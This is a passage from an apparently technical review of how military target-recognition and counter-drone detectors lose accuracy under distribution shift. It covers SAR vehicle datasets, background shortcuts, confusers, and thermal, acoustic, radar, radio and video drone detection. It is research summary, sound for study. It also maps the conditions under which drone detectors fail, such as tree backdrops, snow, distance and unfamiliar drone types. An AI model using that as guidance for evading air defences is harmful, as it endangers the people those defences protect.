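The condition covers both the features the model should use and the features it actually uses. If another feature was constant in training, the model may have tied its answer to that feature without making any training errors, and the answer flips when the feature changes. To apply the theorem, engineers therefore need to know which features their model relies on, which is hard to determine from a trained network.

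For drones, the theorem separates promising transfers from poor ones. A model that distinguishes quadcopters from birds only by the frequency spread that rotor blades add to the echo should also work on a new quadcopter with similar blade lengths and speeds, whatever its body shape or the landscape behind it. A model trained on missiles and birds has no such basis for transfer. Missiles have no rotors, so its training would not have rewarded using blade echoes, and the missile speeds it relies on do not match those of quadcopters.

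Aaronson and colleagues also show that if a kind of object is much scarcer in training than in use, the number of examples needed rises roughly in inverse proportion to the ratio of its share in training to its share in use. If fixed-wing drones made up 1% of the training tracks but make up half of the tracks in use, that ratio is 0.02, and the same guarantee requires at least 50 times as many examples. The guarantee does not apply if the training tracks included no fixed-wing drones. This result supports a modest kind of reuse, in which a force collects some tracks of the new class, even just a few hundred, before it relies on the old model.

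Broad pretraining, which means training a network on a huge and varied dataset before adapting it to the task, can also help. D'Amour and colleagues compared 30 copies of BiT, an image classifier pretrained on the JFT-300M dataset, with their 50 copies of ResNet-50. On the pixelated photographs, BiT's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 55.5%, while ResNet-50's fell from 75.9% to 19.7%. On a separate set of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions, BiT averaged 52.0% and ResNet-50 averaged 25.9%.

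BiT was also a larger network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of varied data. Its copies still differed more under shift than on the standard test. Both test sets also used object classes that the networks had seen in training, such as chairs, although the photographs were pixelated or showed the objects in odd poses. For a missile-defence model not trained on quadcopters, pretraining may supply better features, but developers still have to add quadcopters to the model's possible outputs.

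## Laboratory experiments on military vehicle recognition

Researchers have studied such shifts longest on ground vehicles, in a field called automatic target recognition. Since the 1990s they have trained models on radar images of tanks, lorries and armoured cars, changed one condition, such as the viewing angle, and measured how far accuracy fell. These experiments did not include flying targets, but they show how large the drops can be and which changes cause them.

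### SAR images and the MSTAR dataset

Most of this work uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR). An aircraft carries the radar past a scene, and a computer combines the echoes from many points along the flight path as if one long antenna had received them. This produces a detailed image by day or night and in any weather. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, where the beam did not reach the ground. Clutter is the grainy echo of the grass or soil around the vehicle. The depression angle is how steeply the beam points down, and the azimuth is the horizontal direction from which it strikes the vehicle.

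The standard dataset is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which US defence agencies released in the late 1990s. Its ten vehicle types are the T-62 and T-72 tanks, four lighter armoured vehicles (the BMP-2, BTR-60, BTR-70 and BRDM-2), a howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a lorry and a bulldozer. In the usual test, researchers train on 3,671 images at a depression angle of 17° and test on 3,203 images at 15°. In a survey of MSTAR methods, Kechagias-Stamatis (2020) reports an average accuracy of 96.5% on this test, and 99.1% on a simpler version that uses only one individual BMP-2 and one individual T-72.

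Those scores are now out of date, and they were never much evidence of how models handle distribution shift, because the two sets of images differ by two degrees and show the same vehicles, mostly at the same site. Researchers also have the test images in advance, which Kechagias-Stamatis lists among the dataset's flaws.

The MSTAR programme planned harder tests from the start. In its "extended operating conditions", the depression angle changes more, the vehicle's version or equipment differs, or part of the vehicle is hidden. Other researchers later added artificial noise and coarser resolution. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, favoured software that predicts how a vehicle should look in a given scenario because, they argued, software that matches images against measured examples works only for the scenarios in its reference data. Neural networks trained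 on measured images have much the same limitation.

### Changing the viewing angle

In the most common extended test, researchers train on the howitzer, the BRDM-2 scout car and the anti-aircraft gun at 17°, then test on the same three at 30° and 45°. Across the 18 methods that Kechagias-Stamatis compares, accuracy averaged 98.15% at 30° and 76.32% at 45°, where guessing would give 33%. Accuracy at 30° did not reliably predict which methods would do well at 45°. The method with the best score at 30°, 99.61%, ranked sixteenth at 45° with 70.87%.

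Depression angle matters much more when a model must distinguish more types of vehicle. In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a drone-mounted radar to image 40 types of civilian car, van, bus and lorry in five kinds of scene, at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, used their dataset to isolate the effect of angle. Every network received 230 training images per vehicle type, so only the angles differed. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83–89% on held-out images from that angle. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away from the test angle, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away. Guessing would give 2.5%.

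Accuracy on MSTAR's three vehicles, by contrast, was still 98% across a gap of 13°. The datasets differ in several ways, but the most likely reason is that a howitzer, a scout car and an anti-aircraft gun are easier to tell apart than many of the 40 civilian vehicles. A model that tolerates new angles when tested on a few dissimilar objects may lose that tolerance as classes are added.

Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help. In Shaya's tests at 45°, training at 30° alone gave 71.0%, while splitting the images between 15° and 30° gave 63.9%. The gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle mattered most. Shaya did not test whether much more data at every angle would change the result.

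### Changing the vehicle

Individual tanks in a class such as "T-72" do not all look alike on radar. Early work by Worrell, Parker and Bryant found considerable variation within some vehicle types. *Successive Embedding and Classification Loss for Aerial Image Classification*, a 2017 paper on training methods, shows the effect on MSTAR. A baseline network scored 90.5% on vehicles whose serial numbers had appeared in training and 84.1% on other vehicles of the same types. The best of the new training methods raised the scores to 96.2% and 89.8%, but the gap stayed at 6.4 points.

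Adding training images from a new viewing angle for only some vehicle types can reduce accuracy on the others. Shaya trained networks on all 40 ATRNet-STAR types at 15° and on 30 of those types at 60° as well, then tested them at 60°. The ten types without 60° training images scored 9.0%, down from 22.4% when no type had 60° training images. The networks misclassified 89.5% of the ten types' images as one of the other 30 types. Shaya attributes this to the networks learning to associate the general look of a steep view with those 30. When the two angles differed by only 15°, the loss was about two points.

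The 30 well-covered types scored 69% at the new angle, so a user who checked only those would think the model worked adequately there. Shaya calls the errors confident, but the results include only labels, and low confidence scores might have revealed some of the errors. A drone model could fail in the same way if engineers add recordings from a new radar for only some drone types, because it may start to mislabel the other types as those.

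### Confusers

A confuser is a vehicle from a class the model was not trained on. Many studies leave confusers out. Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments*, observe that developers design most SAR recognition systems to maximize accuracy on a limited set of classes and ignore what happens when a new class appears.

Inkawhich (2022), in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, trained classifiers on seven randomly chosen MSTAR vehicles and used the other three as confusers, the unknown vehicles. Inkawhich measured performance by AUROC, which here is the chance that a classifier gives a random image of a known vehicle a higher confidence than a random image of an unknown one. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. With 25 labelled images per known vehicle,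 the ordinary classifier reached 81.7%.

A second version of the classifier was also trained on unrelated radar images, mostly of ships, for which it learned to spread its confidence evenly over the seven classes. This raised the AUROC for held-out vehicles only to 84.0%, but raised the AUROC for pure random noise from 21.3% to 99.5%. The 21.3% means the ordinary classifier was usually more confident about noise than about the vehicles it had trained on. A developer who tested the second version only on noise would conclude that it could reject unknown objects almost perfectly, although it was still more confident about an unfamiliar military vehicle than a familiar one in about one comparison in six.

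Inkawhich also found that known vehicles at 30° received confidence scores about as low as unknown vehicles at the familiar angle. A threshold strict enough to reject most confusers would also reject most known vehicles seen from the new angle, and a looser one would accept many confusers. In this design, an operator cannot tell from a low score alone whether the object is a new kind or a familiar kind seen under new conditions.

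### How much of the score comes from the background

Researchers have known for two decades that models can identify a vehicle's class from the background clutter in MSTAR images. Shaya repeated the test with ConvNeXt, a modern image network, by blanking the central 96 × 96 pixels of every training and test image, which removed the vehicle and left a border 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It scored 98.5% with the opposite mask, which kept only the central 64 × 64 pixels, and 99.1% with the whole image.

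This shows that the border contains a lot of information about the class. It does not show that a network given the whole image uses it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured that directly. They divided each MSTAR image into vehicle, shadow and clutter, and credited each region with a share of the network's score for the correct class. Their measure, the Shapley value, comes from game theory:

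$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of three regions, and $v(S)$ is the score when the regions in $S$ keep their real pixels and noise replaces the others. The formula averages how much region $i$ adds to the score over every order in which the regions could be restored.

Across eight networks, clutter accounted for between 27% and 50% of the total. Choosing the network with the best test accuracy, 98.19%, would have meant choosing the one that relied most on clutter, which contributed 49.7% of the total, compared with 27.4% from the vehicle itself.

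Li and colleagues traced part of the problem to the brightness of each vehicle relative to the ground around it. This ratio differed between classes in almost the same way in the training and test images. When they randomised it, clutter's share fell, but networks with many parameters still used the texture of the ground. This is a real counterpart to the earlier invented example of drones recorded at a test range and birds at a nature reserve. Outsiders cannot fully explain how it arose because the relevant details of MSTAR's collection are not public.

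ATRNet-STAR shows vehicles in five scenes, but a network can still identify many of them from the background alone. With the vehicle blanked out, Shaya's network correctly identified 63.3% of the images, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The position of the blanked square explains very little of this, since a network given only the square's outline scored 5.2%. The dataset's standard test also splits the images at random, so near-identical views of one vehicle in one place can appear in both the training and test sets.

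Shaya then trained networks on the two plain scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on city, factory and woodland. Networks that received whole images were 96.8% accurate in the training scenes and 22.8% accurate in the new ones. Networks that received only a square around the vehicle scored 94.7% and 30.8%. The background had therefore misled the whole-image networks, but it explains a minor part of the failure, because removing most of it narrowed the drop only from 74 percentage points to 64. Liu and colleagues point to other causes, such as buildings whose shadows hide part of a vehicle and trees whose echoes overlap with the vehicle's.

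### Training on simulated images

A force that cannot collect images of an enemy's vehicles from every side can use simulated images instead. The main dataset for testing this approach is SAMPLE, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, which pairs about 1,345 measured images of ten vehicles with simulated images at the same angles. *IRASNet* (2024) reports that an existing network trained on simulated images classified measured ones with 94.62% and 93.53% accuracy in two tests, which suggests that training on simulated images works almost as well as training on measured ones.

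SAMPLE is an unusually easy test, though, because its makers built the simulated images from detailed records of the actual vehicles they had measured. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) calls these conditions very favourable and unlikely in operations, where real vehicles may differ significantly from the 3D models. The images also cover only azimuths from 10° to 80°. The simulated images still differ from the measured ones. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) notes that the simulated ground is a uniform rough surface whose graininess and brightness differ noticeably from those of real ground.

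*Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports a somewhat more realistic test, in which the vehicles were no longer aligned exactly between the simulated and measured images, and the 3D models of the T-72 and BMP-2 no longer matched the measured vehicles. The best accuracy fell by about 41 points, to 49%. Randomly shifting the training images raised it to 66%. The 3D models still matched for three quarters of the training data, so a force working from photographs of an enemy vehicle might do worse.

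A few measured images can make up much of the difference. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, used an enlarged version of SAMPLE and also trained their networks to reject confusers, which makes the task harder. With simulated images alone, a single network correctly identified 43% of the known vehicles. With 250 measured images added, an average of about 19 per vehicle type in training, it identified 86%.

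They also averaged the outputs of 25 networks that differed only in their random starting values. With the 250 measured images, this raised accuracy on known vehicles to 92%, but with simulated images alone it lowered accuracy to 35%. Averaging cancels only errors that differ between networks, and the networks trained on simulated images alone had apparently all learned similar mistakes.

Confusers remained a problem even in the best case. With 25 networks and 250 measured images, the AUROC for unknown vehicles was 0.95, but overall accuracy was only 74%, counting "unknown" as a correct answer for a confuser. At the chosen threshold, the networks still labeled many confusers as one of two known vehicles.

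### Larger datasets and foundation models

SARATR-X is a SAR foundation model, a broadly pretrained network meant for many tasks. It learned by filling in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images. On ATRNet-STAR, Liu and colleagues compared it with nine other methods, including HiViT, which has the same architecture but no radar pretraining.

| What changes between training and test | Training images | HiViT | SARATR-X | Best of ten methods |
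|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 68,091 | 86.8% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 27,711 | 70.7% | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Polarisation (orientation of the radio waves) | 24,361 | 67.1% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 30–60° | 24,361 | 31.4% | 39.9% | 43.1% |
| Azimuth, from a 60° sector to the other 300° | 18,636 | 22.8% | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Scene, from plain to cluttered | 19,584 | 15.8% | 19.5% | 33.6% |

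Radar pretraining added 17 to 19 points when the frequency band or polarisation changed, but less than 4 when the azimuth or scene changed. The smaller training sets in the lower rows explain only a little of the drop. On another of the dataset's tests, where conditions were similar in training and use, SARATR-X scored 85.2% on 50 vehicle types after training on only 18,071 images.

Pretraining on radar images may even make a network rely more on the background. In Shaya's experiments with the vehicle blanked out, SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR, about six points above ConvNeXt, which was pretrained on ordinary photographs. It led by about four points on ATRNet-STAR. The two networks scored almost the same on whole images, so the usual score would not reveal the difference. Shaya suggests that a network learns a lot about terrain texture by filling in hidden parts of radar images, but did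 not test this. On whole images from new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8% and ConvNeXt 22.8%, but this ranking is weak evidence because Liu and colleagues found the opposite order with different training settings.

Pretraining more clearly helps by reducing the number of labelled examples a model needs. Inkawhich pretrained a network on about 100,000 unlabelled radar images, 90% of them showing ships and none showing MSTAR vehicles. With 25 labelled images of each MSTAR vehicle, it scored 90.6%, compared with 84.5% for the best network trained from scratch. On four vehicles at the new angle of 30°, the scores were 82.0% and 76.3%. A force with only a few recordings of a new drone might gain in the same way, but it would still need some.

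### From parked vehicles to aerial threats

Each of these experiments changes one main factor and holds most others steady, so researchers can attribute a loss in performance to a cause. Moving from missiles to quadcopters changes several factors at once, and the vehicle experiments do not show how the resulting losses combine.

The test conditions were also easy. MSTAR's vehicles stood on flat grass. Liu and colleagues spaced their vehicles apart and flew mostly at night, in light wind and without rain. Nobody tried to hide the vehicles or deceive the radar. A quadcopter moves, and an air-defence radar usually records it as a track and a fluctuating echo rather than a detailed image with a shadow. None of the figures here, including the 57% accuracy at a 15° gap, should therefore be read as a forecast for drones.

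The methods used in these experiments carry over to drones better than the numerical results do. A team with radar recordings of drones and birds can run Shaya's background test on them. The team would remove the part of each recording that contains the object, train a new model on what remains, and measure how often it still gives the right answer. If the new model does much better than chance, the original model's score came partly from the recording site.

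## Laboratory experiments on drone detectors

Drone experiments test the targets that counter-UAS crews face, but they control conditions less tightly than the vehicle experiments do. In the most common design, researchers train a detector on one public dataset and test it on another. The second dataset may show different drones, but it also comes from a different camera, place and team of labellers, and any of these differences can lower the detector's score. Few experiments hold these other factors constant, which is necessary to measure the effect of a new drone type alone.

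### Thermal video

In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), Lenhard, Kels and Koch of the German Aerospace Center trained the YOLOv8l detector separately on several thermal datasets and tested each version on all of them. YOLOv8l belongs to a popular family of networks that draw a box around each object they find. The CST dataset shows drones over cities, mountains, jungle and water. Hamburg2 shows each flight through two cameras, a FLIR and an InfraTec. LRDDv3 shows one drone filmed from another, with heat in false colours instead of shades of grey.

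The table gives average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most drones with few false detections. A predicted box counted as correct if its overlap with the labelled box was at least a quarter of the area the two boxes covered together.

| Trained on | Tested on CST | Tested on Hamburg2, FLIR | Tested on Hamburg2, InfraTec | Tested on LRDDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
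| CST | 0.747 | 0.751 | 0.543 | 0.010 |
| Hamburg2, FLIR | 0.277 | 0.625 | 0.459 | 0.001 |
| Hamburg2, InfraTec | 0.131 | 0.614 | 0.690 | 0.095 |
| LRDDv3 | 0.426 | 0.764 | 0.619 | 0.418 |

Transfer between the two datasets depends heavily on direction. The CST-trained detector fails almost completely on LRDDv3, while the LRDDv3-trained detector does slightly better on CST than on its own test images. LRDDv3's false colours may explain part of this, since the CST detector was trained only on grey images, but LRDDv3 also differs in viewpoint and scenery. The amount of training data does not explain the difference, since CST supplied 124,301 training images and LRDDv3 supplied 18,460.

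Lenhard and colleagues also report errors at a fixed confidence threshold, including the false discovery rate, which is the share of reported drones that are not drones. The false-alarm rate, by contrast, is the share of harmless objects reported as drones. On CST, the false discovery rate was 3.0% for the detector trained on CST and 76.0% for one trained on other data. On LRDDv3, the CST-trained detector missed 99.9% of the drones, and 97.6% of its reports were false. A detector trained on all of Hamburg2 had a false discovery rate of zero on LRDDv3, but only because it found almost no drones.

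The two Hamburg2 cameras allow a much cleaner comparison, because they recorded the same drones on the same flights in the same places. A detector trained on InfraTec images reached an average precision of 0.614 on FLIR images, close to the 0.625 of a detector trained on FLIR images. In the other direction, the FLIR-trained detector reached 0.459 on InfraTec images, 23 points below the 0.690 of the InfraTec-trained detector. The cameras stood in slightly different positions and had different fields of view, so their electronics don't explain all of the lost precision, but none of it comes from the drone type.

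The results also depend on how the drones are labeled. Some teams draw the box tightly around the drone's body, and others include the arms and the blurred propellers. On Hamburg2's test images, the CST-trained detector scored higher than the Hamburg2-trained one under the loose overlap rule, 0.732 to 0.685, but lower under a stricter average over several overlap rules, 0.416 to 0.495. A crew that only needs to know where to point a camera could ignore the difference in box placement, but it can change which detector ranks higher.

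The detectors missed many drones even without a change of dataset. Lenhard and colleagues trained and tested seven versions on CST. The version that missed the fewest drones still missed 41.9%, and 36.7% of its detections were false. The version with the best average precision missed 47.1%, but only 4.7% of its detections were false. Drone size and background explain many of the misses. YOLOv8l missed 70.5% of drones that covered fewer than 64 pixels and 34.3% of those that covered 256 to 1,024 pixels. It missed 11.9% of drones over water and 64.3% of those in front of buildings, although 43% of the training images included buildings. When a drone's temperature was close to that of its surroundings, the miss rate rose from 37.7% to 65.3%.

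Some errors came from the recordings. Many thermal cameras print text on the picture, and isolated characters triggered false detections. In one Hamburg2 sequence, the camera appears to have readjusted its contrast, and the detector lost a drone that remained visible. The detector also repeatedly labelled real aircraft in CST as drones. This last error matters most for air defence, because labelling a crewed aircraft as a drone could lead to an engagement.

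### Sound

Acoustic drone detectors run all day and drones are rare, so the detectors need a low false-alarm rate. *Improving Acoustic Drone Detection Generalization Through Pretraining and Data Augmentation* (Reuter, Ohlenbusch and Rollwage, 2026) reports the share of drone clips each detector detected when its threshold was set to flag 1% of one-second background clips. The team, from Germany's Fraunhofer institute for digital media, had 71 hours of drone sound and 380 hours of background from its own eight-microphone array, and added public recordings for training. It tested on whole recording sessions kept out of training.

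A network trained from scratch detected 86.0% of the drone clips in those held-out sessions, which used the same array and drone models. It averaged 70.1% across five public collections recorded with other microphones at other sites, and partly with other drones. Its detection rate ranged from 16.6% on the hardest collection, called Audacity, to over 98% on two others.

Because the average weights each collection equally, the mean of the other four is 83.5%, only 2.5 points below the result on the team's own sessions. Nearly all of the 16-point fall therefore comes from the Audacity collection. It includes audio from the web, and Reuter and colleagues suspect that compression altered the sound. A microphone at an airbase would not have that problem, but it might have others.

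The team first pretrained the network on AudioSet, a large collection of everyday sounds, which raised average detection on the public collections to 78.3%. It then augmented the training clips, altering them at random to imitate other conditions. Imitating other microphones raised the average to 81.6%, and adding background noise, masking frequencies and shifting pitch brought it to 82.5%. Detection on Audacity reached 66.2%, but the average for the other four collections rose only about three points, to 86.6%.

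Of the changes, pitch shifting most resembles a new drone type, because it imitates rotors turning at other speeds. It added 0.7 points, less than the typical variation between training runs, while imitating other microphones added 3.3. This is weak evidence that the microphone mattered more than the drone type in these collections. A shifted pitch is a crude substitute for a different aircraft, and the order in which the team added the changes could affect how much each appeared to help.

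The false-alarm setting transferred better than the detection rate. On street traffic, every version's false-alarm rate stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the intended 1%. On a mixed collection of everyday sounds, the rate rose to between 1.9% and 2.5%, and most of the errors came from a few kinds of steady noise. The fully augmented version flagged 16.8% of washing-machine clips, 16.2% of chainsaw clips and 14.3% of insect clips. Even at exactly 1%, a microphone would flag about 36 background clips an hour, so an operator would need software to merge or filter them.

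Distance affected detection more than any of these changes. With the familiar array, the fully augmented detector found 99.0% of drone clips within 50 metres, 52.2% at 100 to 150 metres and 2.6% at 150 to 200 metres. Moving to a site where drones are 100 metres further away could therefore cancel all the gains from the remedies.

A high score on an audio test can overstate how well a classifier detects drones. In the preprint *DroneShield-AI*, independent researcher Bayizere (2026) trained a classifier that scored 98.12% at telling drone audio from other audio. A baseline using only four simple statistics of each clip scored 93.25% on the same test. The no-drone clips came from unrelated sound collections, so much of the task was telling one collection from another. Bayizere attributes only about 4.9 points of the score to the network itself.

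### Radar

In *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler*, Kulhandjian and Aslanyan (2026) tested whether a micro-Doppler radar classifier could detect that a drone was of a type absent from its training. They simulated a passive radar, which transmits nothing and uses the echoes of 5G phone signals. The six classes were a DJI Mavic 3, a DJI Phantom 4, a racing quadcopter, a six-rotor DJI Matrice 600, a fixed-wing drone and a bird. They left one, two or three of the drone types out of training.

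The software could not reliably tell unknown types from known ones. The classifiers identified known types with accuracies from 72.5% to 97.3%, but the AUROC for separating known from unknown ranged from 0.245 to 0.630, where guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was lowest when the racing quadcopter was the only unknown type. In about three out of four comparisons, the software rated the quadcopter as more familiar than an object of a known type. With the same two types held out, the same method scored 0.557 in one experiment and 0.489 in another, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

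In the experiments with two unknown drones, the echoes contained enough information for clustering software to sort the drones into almost the right groups without labels. It scored 0.965 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Recognizing that a drone was new was the weaker step, and real software would have to do this before it could group the unknowns. Adding the fixed-wing drone as a third unknown cut the sorting score to 0.544. In the simulation, its single propeller produces 140 to 240 blade passes a second, which overlaps with the 140 to 170 of a Phantom 4. Blade flicker alone may therefore fail to separate some fixed-wing drones from quadcopters, even though they fly very differently.

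All of these echoes came from a simulator, including those labelled "real samples" in the paper. The simulated rotors turn at speeds within well-defined ranges, with no interference from hills, rain or passing birds. A test using measured echoes would train a classifier on quadcopters and test it on fixed-wing drones, with the same radar at the same site. Published results from such a test are hard to find. This is a serious gap because a force that buys a radar to detect quadcopters may next face fixed-wing attack drones.

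### Radio

A radio detector classifies the link between a drone and its pilot, so it distinguishes drone types by link rather than by airframe. It may still work on a new airframe that uses a familiar link, but a new link may look like a new class even on a familiar airframe. The link can also be active without a drone in the air. *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection* (2026) concerns receivers that confirm a drone when only the controller is present.

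The most common test of radio classifiers is too easy. Public datasets usually consist of a few long recordings cut into many short segments, so a random split puts segments of the same recording in both the training and the test set and inflates the score. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) links the inflation to how easily a model can identify the recording a segment came from. It proposes holding out one whole recording at a time and applies this test to DroneRF, a public dataset. It warns buyers that a detector advertised at 99% accuracy may perform close to chance in a new environment.

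Leaky tests can hide failures, but some models do transfer. *Robust Low-Cost Drone Detection and Classification in Low SNR Environments* (2024) trained an ordinary image-style network on drone signals recorded in a laboratory and mixed with artificial noise. The network also worked well in a field test. The location and interference were new, but the seven classes were the same, so the result is evidence that the network can work at a new site. It does not show whether the network would work on a new kind of radio link.

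Detecting that some drone is transmitting is also much easier than identifying which kind it is. On DroneRF, Bayizere's network missed 13 of 1,776 drone windows and raised false alarms on 14 of 384 background windows, but it chose correctly among four classes only 65.2% of the time. The network was small and reached only about 61% accuracy on its own training data, so a larger one might close much of that gap. A buyer should still ask which of the two tasks an advertised figure describes.

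### Visible-light video

Most visible-light experiments change several conditions at once, but Dadboud, Azad and colleagues (2024), in *DrIFT*, built a dataset to study them separately. They filmed several DJI drones from the ground at distances of 0.1 to 1.5 km and made simulated counterparts. They trained Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, only on drones against a winter sky. With real images, average precision was 73.7% against the sky, 29.0% against the ground and 0.5% against trees. With simulated images, it was 67.1%, 54.7% and 0.2%. The view and season were the same throughout, so a detector that works against the sky could fail when a drone descends past a treeline.

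The main comparisons include no detector trained on drones in front of trees, so they cannot show whether that background is hard for any detector or only for one that has not been trained on it. Other results indicate that the effect of trees depends on how a drone stands out against the particular foliage. When the camera was in the air, the sky-trained detector scored 64.8% against simulated summer trees, 10.8% against autumn trees and 0.0% against winter trees.

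Comparisons across *DrIFT*'s weather conditions are harder to interpret. The detector scored 98.7% against a foggy sky and 67.1% against a clear one, which more likely reflects easier test scenes than any benefit of fog. Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Clear Skies*, avoided this problem by rendering the same simulated scenes in different weather, with the camera and the drone's path unchanged. Averaged across their standard detectors, snow raised the share of missed drones by 15.8 percentage points and fog by 12.7, while the false discovery rate hardly changed. A crew would therefore see fewer drones on the display, without extra false alarms to suggest that something was wrong.

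A detector can lose much of its accuracy when the whole dataset changes. In *SimD3*, Pandat, Muvva and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on simulated drones and birds and on real images from the DUT Anti-UAV dataset. Its average precision was 0.823 on that dataset's test images, 0.379 on a second real dataset and 0.218 on a third. The team's changes to the network raised the first score by 18 points over the standard version but the last by less than 3. Improvements measured on familiar images may therefore carry over very little to unfamiliar ones.

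Harder test images may account for part of such a drop. *Securing the Skies* (2025), a survey of drone-detection methods, lists scores of 0.970, 0.678 and 0.498 for one detector on three drone datasets, which suggests that the datasets differ in difficulty. A fair estimate of how much performance a detector loses on a new dataset requires comparing it, on the same test images, with a detector trained on images from that dataset. The thermal experiment made this comparison, unlike the *SimD3* experiment.

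### Drone or bird

Camera-based detectors distinguish drones from birds well on familiar images. *DroneGround* (Pandat, Rajasekhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained on about 45,000 simulated and 10,000 real images. On validation images, it found 98.4% of the drones and 92.8% of the birds. These figures come from labelled images of the kinds the developers had planned for.

Results are less consistent on harder footage. The lowest of the three scores in *Securing the Skies*, 0.498, was on Drone-vs-Bird, a benchmark built around the difficulty of telling drones from birds. The survey also lists a detector that scored 0.98 after its developers combined that benchmark with a second drone dataset, but according to the survey, differences in how researchers split the data limit exact comparison. Because the scores vary so much, a buyer can learn little from the benchmark's name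 without also knowing which recordings the supplier held out.

Detectors must also rule out harmless objects other than birds. Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, trained small networks to separate drones from everything else, with birds, bald eagles and airliners as the non-drone examples. The two larger networks separated drones from familiar birds with average precision of about 0.97. Performance was generally lower and more variable on kinds of object absent from training, and fell most on cranes and jeeps, even though a person would rule out a jeep more easily than an eagle. The networks had probably learned what distinguishes drones from other flying things without learning much about drones themselves.

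The training set had only 328 drone images, so the size of the effect may not carry over to an operational detector. But the test isolates one cause of false alarms, because the drones stayed the same and only the harmless objects changed. The harmless objects also change when a camera moves from an airfield to a construction site, even if the threat is identical.

### How much of the loss comes from the drone type

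The experiments differ in what they changed, and the largest losses do not belong to those that changed the drone.

| Experiment | Drone type | Sensor | Site or background | Result | Data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal, FLIR to InfraTec | Same | Changed | Same | 0.459, against 0.690 with matching training | Real | Lenhard and colleagues |
| Thermal, CST to LRDDv3 | Not controlled | Changed | Changed | 0.010, against 0.418 with matching training | Real | Lenhard and colleagues |
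| Sound, own array to public collections | Partly changed | Changed | Changed | Detection 86.0% to 70.1% | Real | Reuter and colleagues |
| Video, sky to trees | Same | Same | Changed | 73.7% to 0.5% | Real | Dadboud and colleagues |
| Video, clear weather to snow | Same | Same | Weather only | Misses up 15.8 points | Simulated tests | Lenhard and colleagues |
| Radar, held-out types | Changed | Same | Same | AUROC 0.245 to 0.630 | Simulated | Kulhandjian and Aslanyan |
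| Video, held-out payload | Payload changed | Not controlled | Not controlled | F1 score 82.5% to 42.7% | Simulated and real | Pandat and colleagues |

The last row comes from *DroneGround*, which is mainly about identifying what a drone carries. Pandat and colleagues removed every image of a gun payload from training and tested on guns alone. A conventional detector with a fixed list of payloads fell from 82.5% on the main test to 42.7%, measured by F1, which combines the share of payloads found with the share of reports that were right. A large fall was almost guaranteed because the detector had no training examples of guns. The result confirms the earlier argument about closed-set classifiers, but it concerns an attached object, not a different aircraft.

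None of the experiments on real recordings isolates the effect of drone type. A cross-dataset loss is not an upper limit on the loss due to unfamiliar drones either, because other changes can offset it. The CST-trained thermal detector scored slightly higher on Hamburg2's FLIR images than on its own test set, so easier images can hide the loss due to unfamiliar drones. The experiments on real recordings show only that a new camera or background can cause severe losses with no change of drone, and nobody can infer the effect of a new drone type from the total loss.

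Researchers could get better evidence with existing technology. They could record several drone types with one sensor at one site, leave each type out of training in turn, and compare the result with a detector trained on the same number of images, including some of that type. Reuter and colleagues have already recorded DJI Phantom, DJI Mavic and Align aircraft with one microphone array, and Dadboud and colleagues filmed several DJI models with one camera. Both datasets could support such a test if their labels identify the model, although most of these aircraft are fairly similar small drones. None of these experiments measures the much larger shift from missiles or crewed aircraft to small drones.

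### What the remedies recover

Training on labelled examples from the new conditions was the most effective remedy in these experiments. When Dadboud and colleagues trained their detector on simulated drones and tested it on real ones against the sky, average precision was 9.5%. They then tried unsupervised domain adaptation, which uses unlabelled images from the new conditions to make the network respond similarly to old and new images. This raised average precision on that test to 14.0% at best, compared with 73.7% for a detector trained on labelled real images.

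The same method raised average precision for simulated drones in front of trees from 0.2% to 10.7%, the best result of the four adaptation methods compared, but average precision against the sky fell from 67.1% to 62.1%. A force that used this method would lose some performance in conditions it understands, and its detector would still fail in the new ones.

Synthetic weather helped more, though unevenly. Lenhard and colleagues added about 52,000 simulated images of rain, fog, snow and different seasons to a training set of about 148,000 images. On LRDDv1, a real dataset with summer and winter scenes, average precision rose by a mean of 12.7 points across seven detectors. The share of missed drones barely changed, from about 47.3% to 46.9%, so the improvement came mostly from more accurate boxes and better ranking of detections. On DUT Anti-UAV, misses fell from 9.8% to 5.4%, but the false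 discovery rate rose from 2.6% to 4.6%. Part of the drop in misses resembles what an operator could get by lowering the detection threshold.

When the team replaced ordinary simulated images with weather images and kept the total fixed, performance on the public datasets did not consistently improve. The weather images helped as an addition but did not make up for the loss of other scenes. The team had little real footage of falling snow or thick fog to test on, so the benefit in actual bad weather remains largely unmeasured.

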